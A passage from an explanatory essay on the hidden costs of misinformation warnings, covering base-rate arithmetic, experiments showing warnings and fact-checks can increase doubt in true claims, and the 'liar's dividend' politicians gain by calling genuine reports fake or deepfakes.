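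Discernment is 30 points both before and after the warning, so it does not reflect the loss. It can even improve while the person ends up worse informed. If a better warning lowers belief in false claims by 20 points and in true ones by 10, discernment rises to 40 points, but the warning still removes nine true beliefs for every two false ones. To break even on this count, a warning has to lower belief in the false claims by nine times as much as belief in the true ones. Even a warning that eliminated all 40 points of belief in the false claims would do net harm if it also lowered belief in the true claims by more than about 4.4 points.

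The weakest part of the objection is that the count gives every belief equal weight. A parent who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous may come to more harm than one who doubts nine accurate reports about a budget. The result also depends on what people read. For somebody who gets 60 false claims in every 100, the original ten-point warning removes six false beliefs and four true ones. But such people seem to be uncommon. In the NewsGuard trial, most of those who shared their browsing had not visited a single unreliable site in the weeks beforehand. A warning shown to everybody therefore mostly reaches people who would lose more true beliefs than false ones.

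### Experiments on scepticism towards true claims

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent Misinformation Interventions Reduce Misperceptions but Increase Skepticism*, tested whether efforts to counter misinformation also make people doubt true information. About 2,000 people in each of the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook. In six of the seven groups, the posts contained fact-checks, tips on reading the news, or news coverage of misinformation. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true statements and two invented ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

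| What Americans saw | Change in belief in false claims | Change in belief in true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check stressing who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check stressing the claim itself | −0.37 | no reliable change |
| Tips on spotting misinformation | −0.14 | no reliable change |
| Tips on spotting biased news | no reliable change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation | −0.14 | −0.13 |
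| The same coverage, noting that misinformation is rare | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Four of the six messages made Americans more doubtful of true statements. Four also did so in Poland, but none had a reliable effect in Hong Kong. The researchers had designed three of the messages to avoid this problem, including the one about misinformation being rare, but these did no better than the usual versions. More than a third of the American participants failed a question checking whether they had noticed the point of the posts, so the differences between versions may have been too subtle to matter.

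At a reviewer's request, the researchers also calculated discernment, or how well people tell true statements from false ones. The two fact-checks improved it in the United States. None of the other messages improved it in either the United States or Poland, and ordinary news coverage of misinformation reduced it among Poles. A common reply to Hoes and colleagues' argument is that a little extra scepticism is acceptable if discernment improves, but these results support that reply only for fact-checks.

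Base rates make even that success less clear. The American fact-check that stressed who was responsible lowered belief in false claims about three times as much as belief in true ones. This improved discernment, but the ratio is well short of nine to one. Hoes stressed in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies.

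All the effects had disappeared when the American participants answered again a week later. One fact-check is therefore unlikely to make anyone permanently cynical, but it also won't protect them for long. The experiment can't show what happens to people who see such messages every day.

It also provides another reason to be careful with trust ratings. Most of the messages did not change how much people said they trusted journalists, scientists and other institutions, even when they made people doubt true statements, so a survey of trust would not have detected the harm.

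In other experiments too, general warnings led people to discount genuine information. Clark and Lewandowsky's warning that deepfakes exist weakened the effect of a genuine confession about half as much as that of a fake one. But this harm isn't inevitable, since people who saw credibility scores in Prike and colleagues' simulated feed believed true claims more and false ones less. They had accurate comments to read, so they could find out what was true instead of just being suspicious.

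### When a warning about one source does better

A warning about one source can avoid most of the loss of true beliefs if that source is unreliable enough. Suppose ten of the 100 claims come from one outlet, and eight of them are false. A warning that lowers belief in the outlet's claims by 30 percentage points, and affects nothing else, will on average remove 2.4 false beliefs and 0.6 true ones. If only three of the ten claims are false, the same warning will remove 0.9 false beliefs and 2.1 true ones.

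The second outlet may be more typical than it sounds. When Dias and colleagues checked plausible headlines from distrusted publishers, about twice as many were true as contained a falsehood. Correcting such a publisher's false stories individually makes more sense than discrediting it, unless the false stories do much more harm than the true ones do good. Discrediting suits a source whose claims on a subject are mostly false, such as a bestselling author who is repeatedly wrong about cancer.

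The doubt also has to stay with the source that deserves it. Naming the source doesn't guarantee this. In the United States, the fact-check that stressed who had made a claim also lowered belief in true statements, while the one that stressed the claim itself did not. The reverse happened in Poland. These results don't favour either approach, but they suggest that tests of warnings should measure belief in accurate claims from other sources, which most discrediting experiments have not done.

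### Crying "fake news"

A politician may be able to weaken the effect of an accurate report by making readers doubt all accounts, including his own. If he reduces their trust in an honest newspaper to the level of their trust in a rumour site, the newspaper's report should affect their beliefs no more than a rumour would.

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that a guilty person gets from such doubts. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos". Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said that recordings of him insulting women and Black people were "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them.

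Schiff and colleagues tested whether this works. They gave more than 15,000 Americans a report of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, some participants then read an invented reply calling the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and another blamed the politician's opponents. The rest read no reply.

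When the scandal was presented in writing, the reply about uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and the reply blaming opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. The reply blaming opponents raised support most among members of the politician's own party (0.28), but it also raised support among members of the other party (0.17), so party loyalty can't be the whole explanation.

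In three experiments, Schiff and colleagues measured belief in the scandal with a vaguely worded question and found that the replies did not reliably change it. In the last experiment, they asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and belief fell from 44% to 36% or 35%, depending on the reply.

Belief could fall that much without readers being gullible. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a denial should lower belief from 44% to 36% for a reader who thinks a dishonest politician would deny the story whether or not it was true, and who gives this politician only a 28% chance of being honest. The comparison is rough, because the share of people who believe a story is not the same as one person's probability. But readers had only an anonymous report and the politician's word, since Schiff and colleagues had removed the names of news outlets to keep the versions comparable. Belief might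 have fallen less if the report had named a respected newspaper and described its evidence.

It is also unclear how much support politicians gained from the claim of misinformation itself. In the third experiment, calling the story misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising did, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians may be gaining support just by denying the story, as they could before deepfakes existed.

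Video was harder to dismiss. Politicians called a genuine recording a deepfake in four tests, and their support rose in only one, by 0.14. That test was in November 2022, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in February 2021. Fakes have improved greatly since then, so a denial that failed against video in 2021 might be more convincing today.

The replies did not lower people's trust in the media compared with the politician staying silent. But people saw only one reply, and trust was already low. Real campaigns against the press last for years, but their effects are hard to isolate. Chua (2026), in *Filipino trust in news posts biggest fall*, writes that the Philippine decline came amid sustained attacks on the media, but also amid deep political divisions and a shift to social media and AI tools. In the United States, Republicans' trust rose during a year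 of conflict between the Trump administration and the press. The White House banned several outlets in September 2026, just after Gallup finished its interviews.

People can distrust the press and still want it to criticize politicians. Eddy (2026), in *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check*, reports that 80% of Americans think such criticism keeps leaders from doing things they shouldn't, up from 75% a year earlier.

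### Telling a fair accusation from a smear

Liars can also try to discredit honest sources. But an honest critic can give reasons that anyone could check, such as a payment or a missing qualification, while a smear usually just claims that the source lies about everything. If audiences respond only to reasons they can check, discrediting will hurt bad sources more than good ones.

Some experiments fit this hope. In a study by Barnes and colleagues, readers mostly ignored a sentence of hearsay about a sloppy scientist, but not a sentence about consulting payments. Condemning anti-vaccine protesters without saying what was wrong with their evidence or motives did not change people's beliefs about vaccines.

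The liar's dividend is evidence against it. The politicians' replies contained no proof that the stories were false, yet they still worked against written reports. They mostly failed against video, where viewers could see the evidence for themselves. Audiences seem better able to resist an unsupported accusation when they can see good evidence than when they have to decide whose word to take, which is when a source's credibility matters most.

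People can also respond to reasons that sound checkable without checking them. Participants who read about Dr Rivett's funding or George Davis's degrees could not find out whether the details were true, and the experimenters had made them up. A fabricated payment with a date and an amount would presumably have worked just as well. To test whether audiences can tell fair accusations from smears, researchers would have to make equally detailed accusations against honest and dishonest sources and let participants look up the facts.

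A true accusation can mislead people about a claim. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about ChatGPT used real facts but left people's beliefs further from those of most economists. An accuser can also choose which true facts to mention. A payment to a scientist may be real but have no bearing on a finding that several unpaid teams have repeated. Readers need to know whether the fact makes this source more likely to be wrong about this claim, which takes more knowledge than confirming that the fact is true.

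In a separate experiment, Schiff and colleagues found that fact-checking could eliminate the politician's gain from the denial. Fact-checks give readers outside evidence to weigh against the denial, though they will presumably help least among people who already distrust fact-checkers.
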